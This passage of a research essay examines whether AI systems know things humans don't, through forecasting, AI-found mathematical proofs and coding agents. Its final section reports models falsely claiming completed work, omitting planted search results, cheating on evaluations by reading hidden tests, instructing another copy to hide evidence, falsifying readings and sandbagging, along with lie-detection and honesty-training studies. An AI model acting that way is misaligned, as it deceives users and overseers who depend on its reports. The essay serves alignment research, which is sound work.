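1. Choose several hundred open questions on which a human crowd is forecasting, and hide the crowd's figure from the model.
2. In separate conversations, ask the model for its own probability and for the crowd's.
3. Record the crowd's actual figure at that moment.
4. When the events resolve, score all three forecasts.

Step 3 guards against a false positive. If the model predicts a crowd forecast of 0.4 and the real one is 0.8, the model's prediction of the crowd is wrong, and the model may have no information that the crowd lacks. The disagreement set contains only questions where the model's own forecast differs from the real crowd's.

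Nobody seems to have run this test in full, though several studies have done parts of it. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) describes asking models whether they agreed with a statement and whether most people would. The two answers differed in about 10% of cases, so the models don't simply treat them as the same question. But the statements were about common sense, so no later event could show which answer was right.

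*From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) includes the outcome but not the second question. It compares the earnings per share that language models forecast from companies' filings with professional analysts' forecasts and with the earnings the companies later reported. Without help, the models' forecasts fell within the range of analysts' forecasts 41.1% of the time. When the researchers gave the models the analysts' consensus as a starting point, this rose to 59.5%, but the error against reported earnings also increased. The unaided models didn't consistently beat the analysts, so this isn't a case of hidden knowledge, but it does show that a pull toward the human answer made the models less accurate.

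It is also uncertain whether a model's stated probability measures anything stable. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave each model 16 different prompts about the same case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. One set of cases came from Ashokkumar's archive. For the most capable models, a single number inferred from some of the answers predicted the others well, and the probabilities these models stated were fairly good measures of that number. All 16 prompts concerned the model's own assessment or choice, so the study doesn't show whether a model also has a separate number for the crowd's assessment.

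An older method, the Bayesian truth serum, also collects two reports but does not need an outcome. Prelec proposed it in 2004, and *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applies it to language models. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how the others will answer, and an answer scores higher when it is more common than the respondents predicted. That could help with questions that never resolve. But respondents have less incentive to be honest when everybody already knows what the population thinks, and the method can fail with only three respondents. A mistake would also score well if several models made it without expecting the others to.

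The paired test would show whether the model holds two different answers, but not which of them a trained reporter gives. To find that out, an experimenter would collect both forecasts first, then train the model on human forecasts alone, using only questions where the crowd was confident and right. She would then compare its answers on fresh questions with the two forecasts it made for them before training. If its own forecast had been 0.8 and its prediction of the crowd's forecast 0.4, an answer of 0.7 after training would be three quarters of the way from the crowd prediction to its own forecast. Nobody appears to have done this either, so the last of the four questions is still unanswered for forecasting.

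### Is it only combining what people already know?

AI forecasters read and combine what people have written, so a skeptic can say that they add speed but no knowledge. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an essay by a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen, largely supports this. He thinks AI judgment is generally worse than human judgment, and that its advantage is doing in half an hour research that would take him a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters to learn the Pope's travel plans for another. Luo's results also fit the skeptic's view, since the models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, without the background and methods.

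The strength of this objection depends on which human the simulator imitates. A simulator that makes the best possible inferences from what people know would reach the same forecast as the model, so the objection succeeds. It doesn't apply when the labelers lack the time for all that reading, because their forecasts then differ from the model's. A reporter trained on those forecasts could learn to give the labelers' answer instead of the model's.

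Such gaps can be easier to close than the SmartVault's, because the system can show its sources. Someone who reads Amharic can check the election results. The gap is harder to close in the neuroscience case, where Luo's group suspects that predicting a result draws on many noisy signals across subfields, which would leave no short chain of reasons for a labeler to check. "Which result is real?" is still a clear question, and so is any forecast with agreed rules for settling it.

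The crowd also knows things that models don't. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) asked models to forecast without any fresh information, and their combined Brier score, where lower is better, was about twice that of the market price at the latest of the models' training cutoffs. Models do better with search tools. *AIA Forecaster*'s (2025) system did slightly worse than the price on heavily traded markets, but the best mix of the two gave the system about a third of the weight and beat both. So some disagreements between model and crowd are the model's mistakes and some are the crowd's, and an honest report of the model's view would include both.

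*TimeSeek* (2026) found models most competitive when the market price was near 50%, and weakest when traders were nearly sure. Dominus found the same pattern with another method. This is a limitation for ELK, because models have so far had the least to add on questions where people are as sure as the SmartVault's owner.

The owner also wants to know what will follow from an action, but tournament questions are mostly about whether an event will happen. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, about a year earlier, in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash.

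### Practice at simulating people

GPT-4 predicted the results of the survey experiments by simulating the participants. Simulating humans is how the model finds the right answer in this task, and a direct translator would report what the simulation shows. The human simulator that Christiano worried about imitates the social scientist who labels the predictions. If she expects a message to backfire and it persuades people instead, the direct translator would report how the simulated participants responded, while the human simulator would report that the message backfires.

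The skill probably carries over, though, because a model that can answer as a cross-section of Americans has most of what it needs to answer as a panel of experts. The answer to the third question, whether the model can predict the human's answer, is therefore likely yes for forecasting, in sharp contrast to chess and retinal photographs. The evidence is indirect, since the survey study scored GPT-4's predictions against what participants did, not what experts expected. GPT-4 also exaggerated the effects, so the simulated people weren't quite like real ones, but training can favor a simulator that isn't exact.

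The prompt that Metaculus gives its own tournament bots also involves role-play, since it begins by telling the model that it is a professional forecaster interviewing for a job. This may just be a way to get careful work. But a model that takes the prompt literally would say what a professional would say, so a paired test should also include a prompt without the role and check whether the model's "own" forecast changes.

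## Mathematics that no expert had established

Unlike a forecast, which researchers can score only after the event, a mathematical claim can be settled as soon as someone finds a proof or a counterexample. In 2026, language models found many proofs and counterexamples, including answers to questions that people had tried and failed to solve. These answers bear directly on the premise that current models know little that no human knows.

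In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had only found existing papers that contained the solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main catalog of Erdős problems, had marked them as open because he didn't know of the papers.

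### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which a person or a model can write a theorem together with its proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows, by fixed rules, from earlier steps or from a few axioms, and it rejects the proof if any step is missing. The result doesn't depend on how plausible the argument looks or who wrote it. Because nobody has to read or understand the proof, the check supplies ground truth even for proofs that no human could assess.

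People still have to check that the Lean statement matches the question they care about. This is much less work than checking the proof, because a statement may take a few lines while its proof takes millions. The kernel could also have a bug, but programmers have written several versions of it in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that having one computer check another is less circular than it sounds, because language models are statistical while a proof checker applies its rules literally.

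A formal check can take far more work than the proof itself. In May 2026 an OpenAI model produced an 18-page proof about distances between points. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because the proof cites a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean.

### Open problems under a fixed budget

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, wanted to know how often models solve important open problems, since AI companies had disclosed little about their failed attempts. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on 68 conjectures that Bloom chose for interest and difficulty from the 652 problems still open in his catalog in August 2026. A model gets one attempt at each, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time, and must submit a Lean proof of the conjecture or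 its negation.

Epoch tested five models. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, solved two of the 68 problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets, and it solved three more.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
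| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All these attempts together cost more than $220,000. Most of the other problems had two to five attempts each, and none succeeded.

Astra is very unlikely to have read the answers. The models had no internet access, and their offline library contained only papers dated up to 2022. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists June 2026 as the latest published knowledge cutoff of any model tested. The first solution to any of the 68 problems came after that. By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of them, many through a single release from OpenAI.

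### Two conjectures that turned out to be false

A proof of something everybody expects goes beyond expert opinion, but a disproof can contradict it. The disproof in problem 1 is a good example because the problem is easy to state.

Take a set of $n$ positive whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 qualifies, but 1, 2, 3 doesn't, because 1 + 2 = 3. How small can the largest number be? Powers of two give a largest number of $2^{n-1}$, which is half of $2^n$. The set 3, 5, 6, 7 does slightly better, with 7 in place of 8. Erdős conjectured that there is a limit to such savings, in the form of a constant $c$ greater than zero such that the largest number $N$ always satisfies

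$$N \ge c\cdot 2^n$$

A simple count proves a weaker bound. The set's $2^n$ selections all have different sums between 0 and $nN$, so $nN+1$ is at least $2^n$, and $N$ is at least about $2^n/n$. The conjecture removes the division by $n$, claiming that $N$ is at least $c\cdot 2^n$ for some positive constant $c$. Astra's disproof means that for every such constant, however small, some set has a largest number below $c\cdot 2^n$.

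The same conjecture shows why people must check the Lean statement. If it had allowed $c$ to be zero, it would have been trivially true, and a model could have submitted a valid proof with no bearing on Erdős's question. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) identifies this as the risk that remains in formal proof, because a mistranslated statement can yield a theorem that is true but not the one intended.

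OpenAI's 18-page proof shows that a more famous conjecture is false. Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a three-by-three grid have 12 such pairs, and large square grids have about $2n$. Better-chosen grids have more, but he conjectured that the number never exceeds $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ for some constant $c$, which grows only a little faster than $n$. OpenAI announced its model's result in May, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recounts.

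Both disproofs contradict what Erdős expected, though it's less clear how many specialists agreed with him. If most did, a simulator of such a specialist in July 2026 would have answered that the constant in problem 1 probably exists, while a direct translator attached to a model that had just finished the disproof would have answered that it doesn't. Like the SmartVault's owner, the specialist would have had a definite but wrong opinion. The disagreement ends once specialists accept the disproof, because a simulator of a well-informed specialist would then also answer that the constant doesn't exist.

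### The October manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The families amount to roughly 9% of the problems, but this isn't quite a success rate because OpenAI published only results it considered significant. OpenAI had not given the number of failures for its ten results in August, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted at the time.

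About 42% of the main results had a Lean version at the time of that report. A company representative said that OpenAI had released about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs in some and correcting the statements of results in others.

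Human confirmation has been slower. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists several famous problems whose claimed solutions mathematicians had not confirmed at the time of release. The independent panel that OpenAI consulted on how to publish the work did not endorse the findings.

Specialists have examined one result closely. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, all these zeros have a real part between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that it is exactly 1/2. One October manuscript claims that no zero has a real part above 7/8, and another claims a weaker bound of 11/12. Mathematicians call a bound of this kind the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) reports that by late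 October Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof uses, believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct but was still reviewing it.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof connects old concepts, although mathematicians had long assumed that it would need new ones. Dunn described it as a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas. This is a clear example of a knowledge gap without an ontology mismatch. The model found an argument that no person had found, and specialists could follow it because they already knew its parts.

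On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's model. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after volunteers had confirmed that the code compiles, that two independent tools match its theorem to the standard statement, and that several separately written checkers accept the proof. Two of those checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound.

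Here the model's answer and the expert's agree. Understanding AI points out that mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true. A simulator of a number theorist would have said it was true long before anyone had a proof.

The new proof also settles the conclusions of the two October manuscripts, since a zero whose real part is exactly 1/2 can't have a real part above 7/8 or 11/12. It doesn't settle whether the manuscripts' own arguments are valid, because a manuscript can reach a true theorem through a false lemma (a smaller result that the main proof relies on). A reporter could therefore correctly call the theorem true without having assessed the manuscript's proof.

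### Asking whether a lemma is correct

The owner of an unchecked manuscript needs a reporter to answer questions such as "Is Lemma 12 correct?" using the knowledge of a model that wrote the manuscript or has studied it closely. A reporter is not needed when a model has produced a checked proof, because the proof already shows what the model knows.

A direct translator answers according to what the model's state represents about the lemma. If the model has tried the lemma on small cases and one of them failed, the translator says the lemma is false and perhaps gives the case. A human simulator trained on the verdicts of referees, the specialists who review papers for journals, predicts what a referee would conclude from reading the page. A referee with a week follows the main steps, checks some of the calculations and forms an impression.

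| The lemma is | To a referee it looks | Direct translator, if the model knows | Simulator of the referee |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | convincing | correct | correct |
| true | unreadable | correct | not acceptable |
| false | convincing | false | correct |
| false | visibly flawed | false | false |

The reporters differ when a true lemma is unreadable and when a false one is convincing. Both situations probably occur in the October release. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who looked up the solution to one of his favorite problems and found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The manuscript with the sign error may have looked convincing to a reader until OpenAI's audit found the mistake.

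The same mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results, and the model called it "a serious hallucination". A direct translator would give that answer if the model had found a real gap, but a human simulator would also give it, because a cautious referee distrusts anyone who claims to have solved a famous problem, especially in a badly written paper. Distinguishing the two would require knowing whether the proof is valid.

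Later formalization can supply that, but only if the experimenter collects the right cases. A Lean proof shows that a lemma is true, so a test built only from lemmas proved in Lean contains no false ones. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 lemmas, 960 are true and 40 are false, and the referee accepts 900 of the true ones and 30 of the false ones. If the model knows which lemmas are true, a direct translator and a simulator of the referee disagree on 90 of them. Scoring only the lemmas proved in Lean would reveal at most 60 of these disagreements, all on true lemmas that the referee rejected. It would miss the dangerous ones, which are the 30 false lemmas that the referee accepted.

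To include them, someone has to prove the negation of a lemma in Lean. For a lemma about all objects of some kind, one counterexample is enough. A failed attempt at formalization doesn't count, because Lean's library may only be missing the background results, as it was for the unit-distance proof. The experimenter must also keep the lemma's wording fixed, because someone who formalizes a slightly false lemma will tend to add the missing condition and so prove a different lemma from the one the reporter answered about.

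OpenAI's corrections could already supply some of these cases. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI keeps earlier versions public when it corrects a manuscript. For each repaired proof or corrected statement, the experimenter could ask about the original step and the repaired step in separate conversations. A reporter that imitates a referee who would miss the error accepts both steps, while a direct translator rejects the original if the model knows about the error. Seventeen manuscripts are too few for a precise estimate, and any model trained after October may have the correction notices in its training data.

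The sign error alone doesn't show that the model was hiding anything. The model may never have represented the mistake, in which case an honest reporter would also have called the argument correct. Language models are known to write convincing but wrong proofs, and Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, give this as a reason to have models write formal proofs. Reading the proofs to catch errors is slow. When OpenAI tried ten research-level problems in February, it noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

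Mathematics probably meets the third of the four conditions, because the web has plenty of corrections, reviews and arguments about claimed proofs, which should make referees' reactions fairly easy for a language model to predict. It also meets the second, because the question about the lemma has a clear meaning in human terms. Testing the fourth would require the same experiment as for the chess positions, with referees' verdicts on lemmas as the labels. Epoch and OpenAI checked the models' proofs, but neither result shows how a reporter trained on such labels would answer.

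### Long search and latent belief

The simplest reading of these results is that the premise is now false. The disproof of problem 1 was not in any paper, and neither the best expert nor people pooling their knowledge had it. GPT-6 Astra was therefore ahead of every reference human on that question, even the most demanding one, which wasn't true for the blog posts or most forecasts.

The other reading is that Astra didn't know the answer until it had worked it out, just as a person who can solve an equation with an hour's work doesn't know the solution beforehand. Its solution to problem 126 in the benchmark run took 16 hours of working time. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, OpenAI's model needed about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Christiano and colleagues' informal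 test of knowledge requires some feature of the network to reliably track the answer, and nothing in these results shows that any feature did so before the search began. Astra found the disproof of problem 1 in only two of four attempts, so it doesn't seem to have been reading off a stored answer.

The Riemann proof is even harder to credit to the model alone. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* contrasts OpenAI's October results, almost all of which came from a simple prompt, with Alpöge's many rounds of work with Claude, in which his own expertise played a major part. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reprints a letter in which Alpöge says he chose the line of attack and the setting for it. He says Claude then went far beyond him, and that he expected one of its suggestions to astonish other mathematicians.

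The second reading seems right about the network at the start of a run, but it doesn't remove the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. AlphaZero also gets much of its strength from search, and an account of what a grandmaster could learn from AlphaZero would include that search. During a long run, a model decides which lemmas to build on and which to abandon based on its own estimates of whether they are likely to hold, and the final proof doesn't record those estimates. If the owner stops the run after ten hours and asks whether the current approach works, the answer depends on a reporter, and there is no finished proof to check it against.

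Even a finished proof can leave the owner dependent on the model. Alpöge did not release a readable version of the Riemann proof, because his attempts to get one from Claude came to more than 250,000 pages. Lean's kernel guarantees that the theorem is true, but mathematicians also want to know why. IlSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre* reports the number theorist James Maynard's observation that proving a theorem is not the same as explaining why it holds. A model's short explanation could describe the ideas the proof depends on, or it could just be a summary that a number theorist would find satisfying. Lean can't check which, since "the main idea is X" isn't a theorem.

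Epoch's 68 conjectures could also be used to test whether a model holds a belief before it searches for an answer. An experimenter could run the paired test from forecasting on them, using a model whose training ended before August 2026 and giving it no time to reason. If the model leaned toward "false" on problems 1 and 74 while predicting that specialists would say "true", that would suggest it held the belief before any proof. Only 17 of the problems had been solved by late October, so the comparison could detect only a very large difference, but the number of solved problems will grow.

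## Coding agents that know how their results were obtained

People can check a model's proof with Lean, but they usually have less evidence for checking a coding agent's work. A coding agent is a language model that runs programs, edits files and searches the web by itself, sometimes for hours, then returns code and a few sentences about how the work went. The model has a record of every command it ran, but the user has probably read none of it. Of the six cases, this one is closest to the SmartVault, because the user and the model both understand what "the tests passed" means, while only the model saw whether they did.

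### False reports by o3 and Claude Opus 4.5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for that model, acknowledges that the company's earlier reasoning model o3 sometimes claimed to have taken actions or completed tasks when it hadn't. To measure this, OpenAI gave models tasks they couldn't do. In one test it removed the images from a set of questions about charts, and 87% of o3's responses were deceptive.

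OpenAI calls a response deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. A response can meet this definition without the model knowing that the response is false. A model that describes a missing chart may just be filling in what such charts usually show, and OpenAI uses the word "hallucinate" for some of this behavior.

The reasoning these models write out before they answer is better evidence. OpenAI ran an automated monitor on this reasoning in a large set of conversations representative of real use, and it flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from GPT-5's reasoning version. On an internal dataset, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations. If both figures held in ordinary use, the true rates would be about 4.6% and 2.0%. But deception may be rarer in ordinary use than in that dataset, in which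 case a smaller share of the flags would be correct.

The Claude Opus 4.5 case is a single conversation that Anthropic investigated in detail. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an early version of the model fabricating a report of search results that it knew the user couldn't verify. According to Anthropic's system card, the search results themselves were made up by another AI model, not Claude. That model was testing Claude and playing the part of the search tool. It returned news stories saying that Anthropic had shut down its interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside neural networks) amid a scandal. Claude's instructions said that the user wouldn't see the results. Claude left the stories out and wrote an upbeat summary of progress in the field, based on what it had learned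 in training.

To find out how the model had interpreted the stories, Anthropic's researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's activations into features that people label by looking at the texts that trigger them. A feature for prompt injections, meaning text planted to hijack a model, was active on the search results. Features labeled "holding back one's true thoughts" and "fake explanations" were also active in the conversation. The researchers then had the model analyze the conversation instead of answering as the assistant. Of 30 analyses, 12 mentioned that the reply could count as uncooperative or deceptive.

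That is fairly good evidence that the model represented the stories as fake, which they were, and represented its reply as leaving something out. A direct translator would have said no if asked whether Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. If asked what the search had returned, it would have described the stories and explained why it doubted them, but the user got no such account.

Anthropic thinks the behavior most likely came from training that teaches the model to ignore suspicious tool results, and it found the same pattern in other transcripts from training. The card also reports that a feature researchers had labeled as fraud or deception became active when the model played a human character in a harmless role-play, which is a reason not to trust feature labels too much.

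Another of their tests bears on the human simulator. They had the model write the *user's* next message, and in one sample the simulated user said that the search results had been planted as a test. An ordinary user, who couldn't see the results, could not have written that. A good human simulator has to keep the model's knowledge separate from the user's, which the model failed to do in this sample.

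Newer models still make false reports. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* lists failures from that model's system card, including a claim to be monitoring proposed code changes when it wasn't and a verification that it made up. OpenAI still ran its deception tests on GPT-5.4 Thinking and added two behaviors to them, one of which was using a calculator tool to avoid having to cite sources.

### One set of runs and three time horizons

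A model's result can also be genuine even though the model didn't get it the way the evaluator assumes. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, ran into this problem in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In some runs, the model obtained information that the tasks were meant to hide, such as what the hidden tests checked.

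| How METR scores the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | too long to measure reliably |

For example, suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each need 20 hours of skilled work, and it solves two within the rules, cheats on four and fails four. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 33% (two of six) if the evaluator discards the cheating attempts. Only counting cheating as success puts the rate above half, and so the time horizon beyond 20 hours. In METR's case, discarding the cheating attempts also left several of the longest tasks with no data, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

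METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it thinks the model is not far ahead of its competitors. An evaluator who saw only which tasks the model completed would have arrived at the highest figure without any sign that something was wrong.

METR defines cheating by conduct, as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. A count of cheating attempts therefore doesn't show what the model knew. METR had access to the model's unedited reasoning, though, and saw substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment. It also reports that the model concealed misbehavior. Among the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR were attempts to instruct another copy of the model to hide evidence. That is hard to explain unless the model represented the evidence as something a reader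 would object to. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, and METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

### What counts as evidence that a model knew

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a program, and the agent falsely reports that the program now works. The agent may have misunderstood the request, in which case its state contains the same mistake and a direct translator would repeat it. Or it may have failed to fix the program and changed the tests so that they pass. Then its state contains the information the programmer needs, but the agent conceals it. It may also have formed no view on whether the program works and written the kind of report that people accept at the end of a job. That report isn't quite a lie, because it doesn't contradict anything the agent believes, and a human simulator could produce it without working out whether the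 program runs.

An experimenter can separate some of these explanations by changing what the programmer will see. If the agent admits the failure when told that she will read the full log, but hides it when told that she won't, its report depends on what she can check. An agent that misunderstood the request would give the same report both times. An experimenter could easily rerun the Claude Opus 4.5 conversation this way, with instructions saying that the user can see the search results.

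Written reasoning is the most direct evidence when it is explicit. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a test in which GPT-5 falsified readings. When the prompt gave the model a strongly worded goal, it typically reasoned that the goal overrode its usual policy of honesty, so it evidently knew that the readings were false. Without such a goal, it often produced convoluted justifications instead. For example, when asked to report a refrigerator's temperature, it invented a backup refrigerator not mentioned in the task and made up a temperature for it. Reasoning like this could be a cover story or a confused attempt to make sense of the task, and we can't tell which from the text alone.

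In experiments, the most common evidence that a model is lying is that it answered truthfully in another context. A researcher asks a question neutrally, asks it again under pressure to answer falsely, and counts a lie if the answers differ. But the answers can also differ because the model is unsure. A model that gives the right answer 60% of the time will be right on the neutral question and wrong on the other in 24% of pairs (0.6 × 0.4), even if the pressure has no effect.

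Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, where models seemed to give up a correct answer to agree with a user. Some of these changes of answer turned out to be random. When the researchers had GPT-5 review their labels with full information about each case, about a quarter of all the labels changed.

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, reduce the problem by sampling 20 answers to the neutral question and keeping the question only if at least 15 are correct. They define a lie broadly, as any statement the model generally knows to be false, even if it was confused when it made the statement. They chose this definition because it covers the false statements that someone with access only to the model could hope to detect. Christiano and colleagues use a narrower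 test of knowledge, which is whether the model's computation reliably tracks the fact. A statement can be a lie under the broad definition even if nothing in the model's state at that moment represents it as false.

A model may also misreport its reasons because it has no access to them. In one setting, Hopkins and colleagues give the model a prompt with examples in which a star marks the correct answer. The model then picks a starred wrong answer and, when asked why, gives a sensible explanation based on the question's content without mentioning the star. They point out that whatever writes the explanation may never have received the information that the star mattered. In that case, the model is inventing a plausible reason for a choice it can't inspect, and confessing would require information it doesn't have, even if it were trained to confess.

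### Training models to report their own conduct

To address o3's behavior, OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting so. For example, a coding task would need network access that wasn't available, or the browsing tool would return only errors. Whoever sets up such a task knows that it can't be done, so the evaluator isn't fooled and rewards honest answers.

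| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses, coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive responses, broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive responses, missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Unanswerable questions that the model declined to answer | 44% | 53% |

The deception rate fell by 64% to 90% on the first three tests, which closely resemble the training tasks. On the last, a benchmark from outside OpenAI, the model's misses fell by only 16%. The comparison is loose, since the tests measure somewhat different things and the two models differ in more than this training, but it suggests that a model more readily learns to admit the kinds of failure it practiced on than other kinds.

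Wang and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, studied the harder situation in which the evaluator can't check. They built five test settings and didn't let any technique use labels from them, because nobody has such labels in the cases that matter most. Two settings use a released model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, unmodified. The other three use models that researchers had trained to lie or to hide something.

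The most successful technique tested started from about 10,000 invented instructions that tell a model to mislead its users, for example by posing as a car expert who plays down dangerous faults. The test models were then trained on honest replies to questions such as whether the model's instructions could harm the user. None of this training data covered the subjects of the five tests. On average, the share of honest responses rose from 27% to 52%, and to 65% when the prompt also asked for honesty. Training on ordinary code or web text had clearly less effect, so the gain doesn't come only from disrupting a fragile habit of lying.

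| Setting | Model | Sign that the model knows | Honest responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user seems to want the answer for a harmful purpose | as released | answers correctly when asked neutrally | about 80% or more |
| The model plays a role that gives it a reason to lie | as released | states the fact correctly outside the role | about 80% or more |
| The model denies a secret instruction written in cipher | trained to lie | obeys the instruction | about 80% or more |
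| The model does math badly unless it sees a password | trained to underperform | solves the problem with the password | recovers 58% of its full performance |
| The model denies a hidden goal | trained to lie | sometimes reveals the goal outside its assistant role | 36% with training alone |

The first four rows give results for the best combination of training and prompting.

In most of these settings, a human simulator would do as well as a direct translator. A well-informed person can answer the multiple-choice questions and the math problems, and she can check the facts that the model lies about under pressure, so a model that predicted her answers would also score well. A simulator would do worse on the secret instruction and the hidden goal. An evaluator who can't read the cipher would say that she doesn't know what the instruction is, and one who has seen only normal conversations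 would say that the model has no hidden goal. A simulator would repeat those answers.

The cipher result is therefore the most encouraging for ELK. Honesty training on material that people can check led the model to reveal something its evaluator couldn't read. The hidden-goal result is weaker, but Wang and colleagues aren't sure how well that model understands its own goal, so the highest possible score may be far below 100%. They also found that in every setting except the cipher, asking the same question four times with a prompt for honesty produced at least one honest answer more often than asking the trained model once. Repeated asking is useful to someone who can check a confession.

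Neither OpenAI nor Wang's group used labels from people who were mistaken. OpenAI's evaluators knew that the task was impossible, and Claude itself wrote the honest replies for Wang's group, with instructions to be truthful. Christiano and colleagues also assume correct labels, but that assumption leaves out the pressure that wrong labels put on a model. OpenAI names that pressure as one source of the original problem, since a model that tricks a fallible grader earns a high reward.

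Barak and colleagues came closer to that pressure in an experiment on their confessions, which earn reward only for honesty. They trained a model with a weak grader, and the model learned to present answers with the wrong number of words in each line as correct. The grader caught about half of these at first and fewer as training went on. Meanwhile, the model came to admit the wrong count in nearly every confession. Barak's group didn't repeat the training without the confession reward, so it's hard to say how much the reward contributed. In their other tests, GPT-5 already confessed quite well before any confession training and never left out misconduct on purpose, so some of the improvement there may come from more thorough confessions rather than greater honesty.

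Casademunt and colleagues object to studies of models built to lie, since an implanted lie may be easy to detect for reasons unrelated to the technique being tested. They instead studied Chinese open models, whose developers trained them not to state certain facts about Chinese politics and history. These models give answers their developers would accept but occasionally answer correctly, so they evidently learned the facts. The researchers asked 90 questions on these subjects and pooled ten answers to each. The smaller of their two main models stated 26% of the relevant facts, and 73% after honesty training that didn't mention these subjects. No technique removed every false answer.

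Honesty can't be the whole explanation, because training the model on ordinary chat also helped, as did filling its prompt with unrelated questions and answers. Both may just weaken the model's tendency to suppress facts. Those facts are easy to find outside China, and the study's correct answers came from another language model, so a simulator of an informed outsider would have scored well.

Results from Hopkins and colleagues are less encouraging. They trained open models from Google's Gemma 3 family to answer "Did you lie?" about the models' own answers, using half of their categories of lies and testing on the other half. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the categories used in training but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the untrained model. Detectors trained on other lies almost never caught a model that was underperforming on purpose. Hopkins and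 colleagues think the detectors learned what each kind of situation looks like on the surface.

This contradicts the Anthropic results less than it appears to. Wang and colleagues also found it much harder to improve detection than honest answering. Asking their models to judge their own statements already gave an AUC of 0.82, and their best technique raised it to 0.88. In the study by Hopkins and colleagues, a much larger model reached 0.98 to 0.99 without any training. In the Anthropic study, truth probes, which read a model's activations directly, did worse than asking the model.

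### Whether better logs would close the gap

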